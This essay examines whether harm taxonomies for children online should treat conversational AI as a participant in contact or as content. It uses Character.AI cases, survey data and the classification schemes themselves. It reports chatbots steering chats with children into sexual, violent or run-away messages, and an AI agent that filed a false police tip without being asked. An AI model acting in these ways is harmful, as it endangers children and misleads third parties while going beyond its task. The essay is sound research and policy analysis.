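# Should harm taxonomies treat conversational AI as a participant or as content?

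## How online risks to children are classified

A harm taxonomy sorts possible harms into named categories so that people can count them, compare them and assign responsibility for preventing them. Taxonomies of online risk to children usually separate harmful content, which is material a child sees, from harmful contact, which is an interaction that someone starts with the child. Researchers made this distinction in the 2000s for websites and chat rooms, where it was fairly easy to tell a page from a stranger. Conversational AI, which is software that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language, blurs the distinction because it produces text as a publisher does and also converses with its reader as a person does.

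A case from the United States fits both descriptions. In June 2024 an 11-year-old girl began chatting on Character.AI, where users exchange messages with AI-generated versions of celebrities and fictional characters. The Washington Post's *Her daughter was unraveling, and she didn’t know why* (2025) reports that R (the paper withholds her name) began with greetings and complaints of boredom. Within just over two months, several of the conversations had turned sexual, threatening or violent. R had panic attacks, cried at night and told her mother that she did not want to exist. Her mother found the chats, thought an adult predator had written them and went to the police. A detective explained that a chatbot had generated the messages, and that the police could do nothing because "there's not a real person on the other end".

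R's case could be classified as either a contact risk or a content risk. The mother thought she was reading messages from an unseen correspondent who had drawn a child into sexual conversation over several weeks, which would be grooming, a contact risk. The words on the screen were also sexual and violent text unsuitable for a child, which is a content risk. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as *Incident 1498* (2026), which an automatic classifier put under "Exposure to toxic content". *Incident 900*, which concerns Character.AI bots whose profiles openly advertised grooming, has the same label. Yet *Incident 826*, the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had grown dependent on a Character.AI bot in seemingly romantic conversations, is filed under "Overreliance and unsafe use", a heading about how people and computers interact. The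 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar monitor of AI news. Its entry *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025) classifies chats of this kind as grooming and sexual exploitation, and as a harm to health. Machine-made labels are weak evidence of what a careful human coder would decide, but they are the labels that anyone searching the AI Incident Database will find.

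The case for classifying chatbot messages as a contact risk is stronger when the messages build on one another. The BBC's *'A predator in your home'* describes an autistic 13-year-old in Britain who turned to Character.AI because other children were bullying him. The early messages were kind when read alone, but between October 2023 and June 2024 the bot went from sympathy to declarations of love, then to criticism of his parents, then to sexual messages and encouragement to run away. His mother calls this grooming.

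### What a conversational model does

Each character on such a service runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the application passes the conversation so far to the model, which generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Each new reply therefore depends on the user's own words as well as the model's earlier replies, and a conversation that has drifted towards romance or violence is more likely to produce more of the same. Nobody writes the reply in advance, and often only the user reads it.

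The application can also give the model text that the user does not see. A persona is largely this kind of text, describing a character's name and manner for the model to follow in its replies. Memory often works the same way. Software stores facts or summaries from earlier sessions and adds them to the input, so a chatbot can ask about an exam the user mentioned a week ago. Linda Charmaraman, who directs a research lab on youth and media at Wellesley College, told The Washington Post that users may feel a sense of memory and shared experience where there is only "an amalgamation of predictions".

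A companion chatbot is a conversational AI built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, told Fortune that a bank's service chatbot responds to requests, while a companion's makers design it to form or simulate a relationship with the user. The boundary is loose, since a teenager can confide in a homework assistant too. Common Sense Media reported in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

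### What a classification is for

The simplest use of a risk classification is counting. *Classifying and responding to online risk to children* (Stoilova, Rahali and Livingstone, 2023) describes how Insafe, a European network of helplines, checks every call or message against a fixed list of issues and records who made it. Over one year the helplines received 56,891 queries, about two-thirds of them from children. Because they shared a list, staff in some thirty countries could see that cyberbullying had been the most frequent problem for two years. The list also limits what they can see. Insafe added "potentially harmful content" as a category in 2013, and only later separated self-harm, suicide and hate speech, which until then had shared one heading. Before the split, staff could not have used the totals to track suicide content. Calls about chatbots also have to go under an existing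 category, where the totals will not distinguish them from other calls.

Classifying risks also helps researchers see where evidence is missing. EU Kids Online, a research network with teams in 21 European countries, collected nearly 400 studies of children's internet use and coded them by the type of risk they covered. Of the 292 studies that included 12- to 14-year-olds, 95 covered content risks, 102 contact risks and 90 conduct risks, meaning risks from behaviour among children. Of the 27 that included children under six, three covered content risks, two contact risks and two conduct risks. Coverage also varied by region, with conduct risks featuring in 40% of the studies from Northern Europe but 18% of those from Central Europe.

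The categories also affect who is expected to act, because a content category directs attention to whoever publishes or hosts the material and a contact category to an offender. R's case did not fit either category. Kevin Roughton, who commands a task force on internet crimes against children in North Carolina, told The Washington Post that the criminal law on child exploitation assumes "an identifiable human offender". Regulators also use these categories. According to *The risks addressed by child online safety regulation*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Union followed the OECD's scheme in its guidance on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, and British guidance for schools groups risks under much the same headings.

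All of these schemes classify risks, which are different from harms. Livingstone and Stoilova (2021), in *The 4Cs*, define risk as the probability of harm, and harm as a range of negative consequences for a child's emotional, physical or mental wellbeing. In their example, exposure to pornography is a risk that does not always lead to harm. Whether it does depends on how probable and severe the danger is, on how companies design and moderate the service, and on the child's age, skills, temperament and family. In a European survey of 25,101 children that Stoilova and colleagues cite, a quarter said that something online had bothered or upset them in the past year. Livingstone and Stoilova object to official phrases such as "harmful content" because they imply that harm has already occurred, when much safety work, such as teaching digital skills, aims to prevent exposure to a risk from leading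 to harm.

In R's case, the conversations are the risk and the panic attacks are the harm. The Post saw screenshots of the chats and spoke to her mother at length, which provides good evidence of what the chatbot produced and when R fell ill. This evidence cannot establish how much of the illness the chats caused, but classifying the chats as a risk does not require knowing that.

### The 3Cs of 2009

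EU Kids Online built its classification because national studies defined online risk too differently for their findings to be compared. Hasebrink and colleagues (2009), in *D3.2 Report Cross national comparisons 2nd edition*, attributed different risks to a transaction between the child's role online and the motive of whoever is communicating. The child is a recipient in content risks, a participant in contact risks, and an actor in conduct risks. Crossing these roles with four motives (commercial, aggressive, sexual, and values-related or ideological) gave a grid of twelve cells. Problematic sexual material on a website went under sexual content risks, and being groomed under sexual contact risks.

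The network's final report, also from 2009, tied each role to a mode of communication. Content was one-to-many, with the child receiving material distributed to a mass audience. Contact was adult-to-child, an interactive situation "predominantly driven by adults". Conduct was peer-to-peer, an interaction that the child may have started. By 2011 the researchers had shortened these definitions to the ones later authors usually quote, in which the child receives mass-produced content, participates in adult-initiated activity, or is a perpetrator or victim in an exchange between peers.

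The wording of the categories varied at first. Hasebrink and colleagues defined contact in one place as "Someone else making contact", with no mention of an adult, and elsewhere as peer or personal communication. The 2009 grids also put being bullied under contact and bullying someone else under conduct. This fits poorly with a definition of contact as adult-to-child, because children are mostly bullied by other children. The 2011 version puts both being bullied and bullying others under conduct.

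There are two different rules for classifying a risk as contact. The first applies when the child is on the receiving end, whoever the other party is. The second applies when the other party is an adult. An adult stranger who grooms a child satisfies both, so the choice of rule hardly mattered for the cases that worried policymakers in 2009, but it matters a good deal when the other party is neither an adult nor a child.

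Hasebrink and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Aggression and sexuality can occur together, privacy problems span several cells, and a heading such as sexuality covers rather different kinds of risk.

### The 4Cs of 2021

UNICEF, the European Commission, the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union adopted the 3Cs, though in a reduced form. Livingstone and Stoilova found that most organisations using the scheme had kept the three Cs but dropped its second dimension, the motives. Commercial risk appeared only in that dimension, so it was largely overlooked just as companies were collecting far more data about children, and calls for a fourth C followed.

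In October 2020, as part of an EU-funded project on children's online lives, Livingstone and Stoilova held an online workshop with 125 participants from more than 20 countries, all members of Insafe or of INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting illegal material. They asked the participants which risks they were seeing, whether they used classifications, and where the existing ones fell short. Most found classifications useful for spotting new risks, following trends, arguing for budgets, sorting helpline calls and planning campaigns. Some did not need one, and some preferred to build their own from the calls they received.

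The practitioners agreed on three criteria for a good classification:

- **Flexibility:** it should be broad enough to take in new risks as they appear.
- **Clarity:** risks should not overlap, and they should match the problems that children and practitioners report.
- **Examples:** each cell of the grid should hold real cases that parents and policymakers would recognise.

The practitioners wanted clarity, but they also wanted room for "hybrid threats" that belong in more than one category. Identity theft, for instance, can be a contact, conduct or contract risk depending on the circumstances. The practitioners did not resolve how a scheme can keep its categories distinct and still allow for hybrids. Filing one chatbot incident under several headings raises the same problem.

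The workshop participants recommended two structural changes: adding a fourth C and adding a set of cross-cutting risks. They preferred to call the fourth C "contract" rather than "commercial" or "consumer", because schools and public bodies also bind children to terms and process their data. They discussed a fifth C, perhaps for the consequences of risk or for criminal acts, but decided to leave that to each country or organisation. The workshop took place two years before ChatGPT was released, so although it is good evidence of what helpline staff want from a classification, it doesn't show where they would put a chatbot.

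The table sets the wording of 2021 beside the earlier versions.

| Category | EU Kids Online, 2009 | EU Kids Online, 2011 | Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021: the child... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Recipient of mass-distributed content | "Receiving mass-produced content" | "engages with or is exposed to potentially harmful content" |
| Contact | Participant in an interaction that adults mostly drive | "Participating in (adult-initiated) online activity" | "experiences or is targeted by contact in a potentially harmful adult-initiated interaction" |
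| Conduct | Actor in an interaction the child may have begun | "Perpetrator or victim in peer-to-peer exchange" | "witnesses, participates in or is a victim of potentially harmful conduct" |
| Contract | No such category; commercial risk is a motive | No such category; commercial risk is a motive | "is party to and/or exploited by potentially harmful contract or commercial interests" |

Content no longer has to be mass-produced. It may come from other users or from the child, and it "may be shared widely or not". Contact still requires an adult, whom the child may or may not know. Conduct typically arises among peers, though not always peers of equal status, and now includes user communities that promote self-harm or eating disorders. Contract risk covers gambling, exploitative marketing and insecure services, and Livingstone and Stoilova note that automated data processing can play a part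 in it. They also replaced the earlier verbs, because "participating" in contact risk could suggest that a child had willingly taken part in abuse, and "receiving" content could suggest that children never look for it.

The second dimension keeps three types of risk (aggressive, sexual and values) now that commercial risk has its own category. In the sexual row, pornography falls under content, grooming under contact, non-consensual sexual messages under conduct, and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) under contract. The values row lists, in the same order, misinformation, radicalisation, harmful user communities and persuasive design. Risks to privacy, to physical and mental health, and to equal treatment cut across the whole grid. R's deteriorating mental health would count as a cross-cutting risk wherever the conversations themselves were classified.

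Livingstone and Stoilova describe risk as relational, arising where a child's own choices meet "the agency of others operating in the digital environment". They add that this agency can work "through automated processing" as well as through the way companies design and run digital services. The phrasing leaves some doubt about whether an algorithm can be one of the "others" or is only a means by which companies and people act, though "through" favours the second reading. Automated processing appears in the definition of only one of the four categories, contract.

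The 4Cs scheme uses the word "participant" differently from the dispute over chatbots. On the website of Better Internet for Kids, the European Commission's child-safety programme, the columns of the 4Cs grid are captioned "Child as recipient", "Child as participant", "Child as actor" and "Child as consumer". "Participant" there describes the child's position in a contact risk, whereas the dispute is about how to classify the chatbot. On the participant view, a taxonomy should record the model as a counterpart in an interaction, which does not mean calling it a person. On the content view, a taxonomy should record the model's output as it would any other text or image. A child can be a participant in the grid's sense under either view.

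### The OECD typology of 2021

The OECD revised its typology at almost the same time. Molnar (2021), in *Children in the Digital Environment*, lists content, conduct, contact and consumer risks, the last roughly matching the contract risks of the 4Cs. Contact is defined more loosely. Contact risks "occur when children interact in the digital environment", and they differ from conduct risks in that the child is the victim of the behaviour, not the one responsible for it. Molnar does not require an adult to be involved, so cyberbullying can be a conduct risk for the child who does it and a contact risk for the child who suffers it, much as in the grids of 2009. Some of the subdivisions do depend on the other party, since one covers encounters that take place "with the intention to harm the child" and another covers encounters that could be prosecuted. A fourth subdivision covers anything problematic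 that fits none of the others.

In the OECD's scheme, Molnar groups artificial intelligence with biometrics, predictive analytics and internet-connected devices as "advanced technology", one of three risks that cut across all the categories. The other two are privacy, and health and wellbeing. The examples, which reflect the technology of the time, are educational software that collects pupils' data, algorithms that reproduce prejudice against disabled people, and systems that try to predict which pupils will drop out. In all of them, AI processes information about children but does not converse with them. Pinsent Masons has since used the same heading for the "intense romantic or confessional attachments" that young people may form with AI chatbots.

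The practitioners whom Livingstone and Stoilova consulted did not adopt the idea of a cross-cutting technology risk. The two researchers suggest this may be because every online risk has a technological side, and because most of the OECD's examples already belonged under contract, privacy or discrimination. The first reason also applies to chatbots. A label that records the presence of AI distinguishes R's case from one with a human groomer, but it does not settle whether she was exposed to a text or interacted with something that replied to her.

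## Does a chatbot fit the definition of content or of contact?

Whether R's chats posed a content risk or a contact risk depends on the conditions for each category. The published definitions state some of these conditions, but others are only implied by the examples. Listing grooming under contact, for instance, assumes a good deal about how groomers behave. A companion chatbot mostly fails the conditions stated in the 4Cs definition of contact but mostly meets the unstated ones.

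### The conditions for content

Unlike an ordinary conversation, a web page or a photograph exists before anyone views it, is the same for every viewer, and remains available for other people to inspect.

Older definitions explicitly require content to be the same for everyone. In the OECD's 2011 version, which Molnar quotes, the child meets "content available to all Internet users in a one-to-many relationship". This also implies a second condition, that the content already exists. EU Kids Online's phrase "mass-produced content" implied both conditions too. Livingstone and Stoilova dropped them in 2021, when they allowed for content that a single user makes and hardly anyone sees.

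The examples, such as pornography, gore and extremist posts, suggest that content is something a moderator can open, judge and remove without knowing who else has looked at it, although none of these definitions states this condition. Much everyday safety work relies on it. In guidelines on protecting minors published in October 2025, the European Commission asks platforms to stop recommending harmful material to children, including items that users have flagged. Flagging an item protects other children only if they would otherwise have seen the same item.

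A chatbot generates each reply during the conversation. Two children who type the same question can get different answers, because most applications choose partly at random among the likely next words.

Inspection gives a mixed result. Anyone with access to the account can read the transcript afterwards, as R's mother did. But the transcript gives little idea of what the next child will receive, so anyone who wants to check the service has to talk to it. Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American parents' group, held 50 hours of conversation with Character.AI chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. They could have reviewed a website just by reading it. Single messages can also mislead. A reviewer who saw only an early message from the BBC's case would have had no reason to object.

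A chatbot fits poorly with the idea of content that the examples suggest, but it does fit the looser 2021 wording. A human groomer's messages fit that wording equally well, since they are text that one user wrote and one child read. Yet nobody classifies them as content, because the contact category describes the situation better. The content definition is therefore too broad to settle where a chatbot belongs, and the answer depends on whether contact applies.

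### The conditions for contact

Contact has more conditions than content, and they differ between schemes. The table gives the basis for each condition and whether a companion chatbot meets it.

| Condition | Basis | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| There is another agent | Implied by "interaction" in the 4Cs | Yes, if an agent is anything that produces its own replies; disputed, if an agent must have intentions |
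| The agent initiates | Explicit in the 4Cs; absent from the OECD's definition | Usually not the conversation, but sometimes the harmful part of it |
| The agent is an adult | Explicit in the 4Cs; absent from the OECD's definition | No |
| It addresses this person | Partly explicit in the 4Cs ("is targeted by") | Yes |
| It adapts to replies | Inferred from grooming and radicalisation | Yes |
| It persists over time | Inferred from grooming and stalking | Yes, if the user returns and the application keeps the history |
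| It has an aim | Explicit for one OECD subtype (intention to harm); otherwise inferred | The company has aims; whether the model has any is disputed |
| Someone can hold it to account | Inferred from the OECD subtype for encounters open to prosecution | Not the model; possibly the company |

The most obvious obstacle to classifying a chatbot as contact is the mention of an adult. A persona may claim to be 35, but the model behind it has no age. How much this matters depends on the definition's wording. Livingstone and Stoilova reproduce a version of the earlier 3Cs, published in 2017 by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, in which a child takes part in "risky communication, such as with an adult seeking inappropriate contact". The words "such as" make the adult an example rather than a requirement. R's chats would qualify under Molnar's definition, which requires no adult, though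 probably as an "other" problematic encounter rather than one with an intention to harm.

In the phrase "adult-initiated interaction", "initiated" has to refer to the harmful part of the exchange rather than the first message. Otherwise the definition would exclude cases where a child writes first to an adult who later turns the conversation to sex, which any helpline would call grooming. The same reading would cover the chatbot in the BBC's case, because although R sent the first messages, the chatbot turned sexual only later.

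A companion chatbot meets the conditions of address, adaptation and persistence much more easily. *AI chatbots and companions*, an advisory from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes apps that simulate personal relationships and adapt to what users type, in ways that "feel personal and realistic". A groomer also adapts to a child's replies, using them to learn what that child is missing and how far the next message can go.

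A risk can count as a contact risk even if nobody adapts what they say to the child. Better Internet for Kids lists "unwanted surveillance" among aggressive contact risks, and someone can watch a child without saying anything. The European Commission also counts phishing as a contact risk, though a fraudster may send the same message to thousands of people. In grooming and radicalisation, the main contact risks that people compare chatbots with, someone typically does address the child and adapt to their responses.

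The Commission's guidelines adopt Molnar's grid, including the contact category, which could have included chatbots. The annex instead puts them under the cross-cutting heading of advanced technology risks, because they might "provide harmful information or be used for grooming by exploiting vulnerabilities". This entry covers both a content risk (harmful information) and a contact risk (grooming). The phrase "be used for" also leaves it unclear whether a human has to be doing the grooming.

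### Hard cases

Cases from outside the companion apps help show which conditions matter most. The recipient is a child in every row of the table except the last.

| Case | Content conditions | Contact conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false homework answer | New text, but similar questions bring similar answers, and a teacher can check it alone | The child starts; little adaptation or persistence | Content |
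| Sexual role-play the user requested | New text for one reader | The bot addresses and adapts but does not initiate | Content if initiation decides; contact if adaptation decides |
| Sexual role-play the bot began | New text for one reader | The bot initiates the harmful part, addresses and adapts; no adult | Contact in all but the adult |
| A bot that messages first | A stock notification exists beforehand; a personal message does not | The bot initiates and addresses; it adapts if it draws on earlier chats | Contract if stock; contact if personal |
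| A persona written by another user | The description meets all three; the replies do not | The author is absent; the model addresses and adapts | Content for the description; the chat needs its own label |
| A human groomer using a model to write messages | New text for one reader | Groomer and model together meet all eight | Contact |
| A video recommender | Each video meets all three; the feed does not | It adapts and persists but does not address the child | Content for the video; contract for the feed |
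| One-sided attachment to a television presenter | The programme meets all three | An adult initiates, speaks as if to each viewer and persists, but does not adapt | Content |
| An agent that sends police a false tip | Text that the police can inspect | The agent acts unprompted on people outside the conversation | Neither |

Researchers have studied attachment to television presenters the longest. In 1956, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl wrote in the journal *Psychiatry* that radio, television and film give audiences an illusion of meeting the performer face to face, and they called the result a para-social relationship. It is an illusion, they write in a passage that *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’* reproduces, because the relationship is "inevitably one-sided, and reciprocity between the two can only be suggested". The performer may seem to adjust to the audience,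 for example by pausing for an answer, but Hippel (2003), in *Parasoziale Interaktion*, stresses that the lack of real reciprocity is the decisive difference from an ordinary social encounter. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, explains that what the performer does reaches the viewer, but the viewer's reaction cannot reach the performer.

Later researchers distinguished parasocial interaction, which happens while someone is watching, from parasocial relationships, which last between programmes. A viewer can therefore stay attached for years to a presenter, a real adult who started the relationship and speaks as if to that viewer alone. Taxonomies would still put the programme under content. These features do not make the presenter a contact risk, because nothing the viewer says changes what the presenter says next.

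Researchers often call relationships with chatbots "parasocial", but the term fits poorly. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that Liu, in a 2025 review of research on attachments to AI, warns against applying the concept uncritically because modern chatbots reciprocate and adapt more than the 1956 definition allows. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) finds that the key difference is AI agents' ability to "talk back", which makes reciprocity possible. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play on Character.AI, also describes the bots' replies as dynamic and adaptive, but says they create an "illusion of reciprocity".

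These two studies are less opposed than they sound, because reciprocity can mean two things. In Schramm's sense, each side's actions reach the other and change what happens next, which is plainly true of a chatbot. Reciprocity can also mean that each side cares about or understands the other, and that depends on what a language model is. The parasocial definition uses Schramm's sense, so attachment to a chatbot falls outside it whether or not the model cares about or understands the user. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, goes further and calls the result "a distinctive relationship-like form". It attributes this form to the combination of direct response, a conversational history users can return to, and an identity they can configure.

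Unlike the presenter, a video recommender adapts to each child continuously, using what the Commission calls implicit signals, such as how long the child watches and what the child clicks on. But it never addresses the child, and it selects among existing videos that anyone can inspect. Molnar worries about feeds that gradually lead children from what first interested them to unsuitable material, and discusses them under commercial profiling, a consumer risk. Better Internet for Kids puts "information filtering" and "persuasive design" under contract. Neither treats the feed as contact. A companion chatbot both addresses the child, as the presenter does, and adapts to the child, as the recommender does. Since neither the presenter nor the recommender counts as contact, this combination is the best argument from the definitions' own examples for moving the chatbot's conversations towards contact.

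Suppose an adult seeks out a child to groom, decides what to get from that child, and has a model write the messages. This is clearly contact, and it remains contact if the adult stops reading the replies and lets the software run the conversation. The software addresses the child and adapts to the replies, but the adult began the conversation, set its aim, and can be arrested for it. Now suppose a companion app produces the same messages with no adult involved. Because the child reads the same words in both cases, a taxonomy that calls the first conversation contact and the second content is classifying them by who is responsible. Police have good reason to classify them that way, but a helpline worker trying to understand what the child went through does not.

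The two kinds of risk can also occur in sequence. eSafety's *AI companions information sheet educators* (2025) warns that using AI companions can make it easier for human predators to groom young people, online and in person. A record of such an incident would need to cover both the chatbot and the predator.

The two sexual role-plays differ only in who began them, which matters less than it seems to. If a child asked an adult stranger for sexual role-play and the adult agreed, the child's request would not excuse the adult. A request doesn't remove the content risk in the 4Cs either, because their wording allows for children who seek content out. The Commission's narrower wording describes minors who are "unexpectedly and unintentionally exposed" to content, which would exclude a child who asked for it. In practice, it may be hard to tell who began, since a child's vague hint can be enough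 to start the role-play.

When a chatbot uses a persona that another user wrote, the persona's description and the chatbot's replies need different labels. The description is ordinary user-generated content, and a moderator who reads it can remove it for everyone, as with the Character.AI profiles in Incident 900 that advertised grooming. The persona's author did not write the replies, may never see them and does not know who is chatting. A single label for the whole incident would hide either the description, which a moderator could have caught, or the replies, which did the damage.

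A bot that messages first meets the condition of initiation, but so does a reminder to practise the piano. An identical message sent to every user at six o'clock is marketing, which a contract category already covers. The Commission addresses a related problem under commercial practices, asking platforms not to expose minors to AI systems that nudge them for commercial purposes, "particularly through conversational or advisory formats such as chatbots". If the bot asks how an argument with a parent turned out, the message is addressed to one child and adapts to what that child said earlier. Such a message is closer to contact, even if the company sent it for commercial reasons.

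The false homework answer is the easiest case to leave under content. Better Internet for Kids already lists misinformation there, and a teacher can find the mistake from the question and answer alone. A term's worth of such answers might lead a child to stop checking them, which would be a different risk that couldn't be seen in any single answer.

An AI agent that submits a false tip to the police fits neither category. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form saying it might have information on a case. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic in October and found that it was marked as spam in their records and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.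 Little harm followed, but if the tip had reached detectives, it could have wasted their time or raised a family's hopes.

Content, contact, conduct and contract all describe the position of a child who is using a service. Here the people at risk were investigators and bereaved families, none of whom had used a chatbot. Conduct is the closest category, because it covers what someone does to others, but the actor in a conduct risk is a child. A taxonomy that includes agents needs a category for harm to third parties, and classifying AI as either a participant or content does not provide one.

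### Three questions that arguments run together

People who disagree about whether a chatbot is content or contact are often answering different questions. These include what the model is, how the user experiences it, and which category best predicts and prevents harm. Answers to the first two don't settle which category to use, so it doesn't follow that a chatbot is content because it is only a program, or that it is contact because children treat it as a friend.

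What the model is matters for three conditions in the contact table: agency, aims and accountability. Laws that depend on intent face the same problem more acutely. But the hard cases show that being a person does not decide the category, since a television presenter is an agent and still comes under content. The participant view requires only that a chatbot's conversations address one person and adapt to that person's replies, so someone could believe that a language model only predicts text and still put its conversations under contact.

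According to *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots*, from the British online safety charity Internet Matters, 35% of the children who use chatbots say it is like talking to a friend, and six in ten parents worry that their children believe chatbots are real people. The 35% does not confirm the parents' fear, because a child can compare a chatbot to a friend while knowing that it is software. However, the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*, on research by Nomisha Kurian, notes that children find it difficult to separate something that sounds human from the fact that it may be incapable of a real emotional bond.

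Risk classifications have never been based on how the user experiences an interaction, though. When a 40-year-old man pretends to be a 13-year-old girl, his victim feels they are talking to another child. The 4Cs still treat this as adult contact, because the scheme classifies what is happening and not what the child believes. Similarly, a television programme does not become contact because a viewer feels a strong intimacy with the presenter. Experience may help explain why a conversation does harm, for example if a child tells a "friend" things they would never type into a website. Whether it does is a question for research on people's social responses to machines, and a classification cannot assume the answer.

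The most important question for a harm taxonomy is which category best predicts and prevents harm, and it is also the question with the least evidence. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence of a general causal link between design features and emotional or relational harms, but growing evidence that chatbot use and such harms are correlated. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports that some Character.AI users missed real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. These are the users' own accounts, without a comparison group, and people have also missed engagements because of novels and video games. A good test would compare people who read a given kind of material as fixed text with people who encountered it in a conversation that adapted to them. If the second group came to more harm, a label that recorded only the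 text would omit something that predicts harm.

In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks and found 144 categories clear enough to code. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's condition or the effect on the user. In ten of those 15, the AI system is the source of the problem. No category covers a child who tells a chatbot that somebody else is hurting them. Child abuse appears repeatedly, but as something a model must not produce or assist.

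The two researchers then wrote five invented messages based on research into how children disclose abuse, and sent them to six consumer chatbots in August 2026. One message mentioned violence at home in a request for homework help, and all six replies to it scored in the lower half of a four-level scale. The top level required an open follow-up question of the kind trained interviewers ask, and none of the 30 replies reached it. All six chatbots recognised the harm when the child in another message reported a friend's abuse and asked how to keep it secret. The test was small and the researchers scored it themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often chatbots respond in these ways to real children.

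Neither label covers the failure in a reply that explains volcanoes and ignores a child's injured arm. The reply contains nothing harmful, so it fits no content category. The contact category of the 4Cs covers harmful interactions that an adult starts, but the harmful interaction here happened at home, between the child and another person. Treating the model as a counterpart would at least make it possible to ask how it responded. But a category for the child's own situation would help this child most, and settling the dispute between content and contact would not supply one.

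### What carries over to adults

In the children's scheme, the phrase "adult-initiated" identifies the side with more power and makes the child's apparent agreement irrelevant. A scheme for adults has to do both in some other way, because nearly everyone who contacts an adult is an adult, so the phrase wouldn't distinguish one contact from another.

An imbalance between the two sides could replace age in the definition of contact. A romance fraudster and the victim may both be 50, and the contact is dangerous because the fraudster is lying about who they are and what they want. With a companion chatbot, the imbalance might lie in a stored history of everything the user has confided, or in the user's dependence on a service that the company can alter overnight. Whether either amounts to a risk would depend on the person and the product, whereas an adult's sexual interest in a child is always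 dangerous.

Who initiates an interaction matters more when the user is an adult, because an adult's consent counts. Sexual role-play is a risk to a child whoever starts it. It may pose no risk to an adult who asked for it, but could amount to harassment if the bot started it unasked. Requested role-play therefore changes more than any other case in the hard-cases table. The false homework answer, the video feed, the presenter and the police tip are classified the same way at any age.

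Address, adaptation and persistence apply unchanged to adults, since none of them refers to age, and so do the three conditions for content. This is an inference from the wording, because the practitioners who helped shape the 4Cs worked in child protection and were thinking about children. The systems that screen chatbots for users of all ages offer little to compare it with. Egal and Taskin coded every category in two widely used filters, Meta's Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, as a property of the output, so by their coding neither filter has a category for contact.

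## What the EU Kids Online surveys show about children and AI

Livingstone and Stoilova, who wrote the 4Cs, also helped design a survey that asked children across Europe about AI. EU Kids Online (2026) published the first results in February 2026 as *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI*. National teams surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries between April and November 2025, using a questionnaire designed for use in schools. Researchers also interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries, choosing only those who had used generative AI at least occasionally.

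Before the AI questions, children read that generative AI creates new content when someone asks it to, for instance by writing a text, chatting or making pictures. The explanation named ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL-E and Midjourney but no companion apps such as Character.AI, so children who used only companion apps had to work out for themselves that the questions covered those apps. The children then ticked what they had used generative AI for in the past month.

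### What children use AI for

Overall, 72% of the children had used generative AI for at least one purpose, from 45% of 9- and 10-year-olds to 86% of 15- and 16-year-olds. The percentages in the table are shares of all children, including those who had not used AI.

| Purpose in the past month | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising or explaining a longer text | 35% | Finland, 15% | Belgium, 59% |
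| Writing essays or stories for school | 33% | Finland, 14% | Belgium, 48% |
| Something else | 29% | Ireland, 6% | Czech Republic, 54% |
| Recommendations on what to do, watch, listen to or buy | 25% | Malta, 10% | Serbia, 40% |
| Creating images or videos | 16% | Malta, 6% | Portugal, 24% |
| Advice on physical health or fitness | 15% | Malta, 4% | Portugal, 23% |
| Talking about worries and getting advice | 15% | Ireland, 3% | Italy, 24% |
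| Creating deepfakes | 4% | Ireland, 0% | Croatia, 9% |

The averages weight every country equally except Malta, which counts for a quarter as much, so they describe a typical country more than a typical European child. Differences in respondents' ages also distort comparisons between countries. Belgium ranks highest for both summarising and writing, but only eight of its 981 respondents were under 13, and older children generally use AI more.

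Children in Italy were more likely than children in Ireland to have talked to AI about their worries, partly because more of them used AI at all (89% compared with 40%). But even among children who used AI, more than one in four in Italy had talked to it about their worries, compared with fewer than one in ten in Ireland. The rest of the gap could reflect how children in each country see the technology, or how translators worded the question.

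EU Kids Online concluded that generative AI is not yet a dominant source of personal or emotional support for most children. The 15% figure supports this, but the survey item behind it combines talking about worries with getting advice and doesn't measure how often children do either. A child who once asked a chatbot for a tip on staying calm in a test would tick the same box as a child who confides in one every night.

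The researchers asked about motives in only six countries: Switzerland, Estonia, Finland, Croatia, Italy and Norway. Saving time was the most common reason for using AI, at 43%, and 12% said they trusted AI more than other sources. None of the eleven reasons in the published results was about companionship or wanting someone to talk to. Children also gave reasons for their AI use as a whole, so a child who used AI for both homework and worries might have ticked "to save time" while thinking only of homework.

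All of these figures depend on what children noticed and were willing to admit. Snapchat and Google have built AI into services that children already use, and the researchers suggest that children reported some of this use as "something else". Some children may also have been reluctant to say on a school questionnaire that they discuss their worries with a chatbot.

### Why the Czech figures differ

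*Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents* (Jaron Bedrosova, Dvorak and colleagues, 2026) is the Czech team's own report on the same survey. It puts the figure for worries at 22%, compared with 19% for the Czech Republic in the comparative report.

The obvious reason is the difference in age range. The national report covers 2,607 children aged 9 to 17, and the comparative report leaves out the 17-year-olds, which reduces the Czech sample to 2,344. Older teenagers use AI more, so including them should raise the figure.

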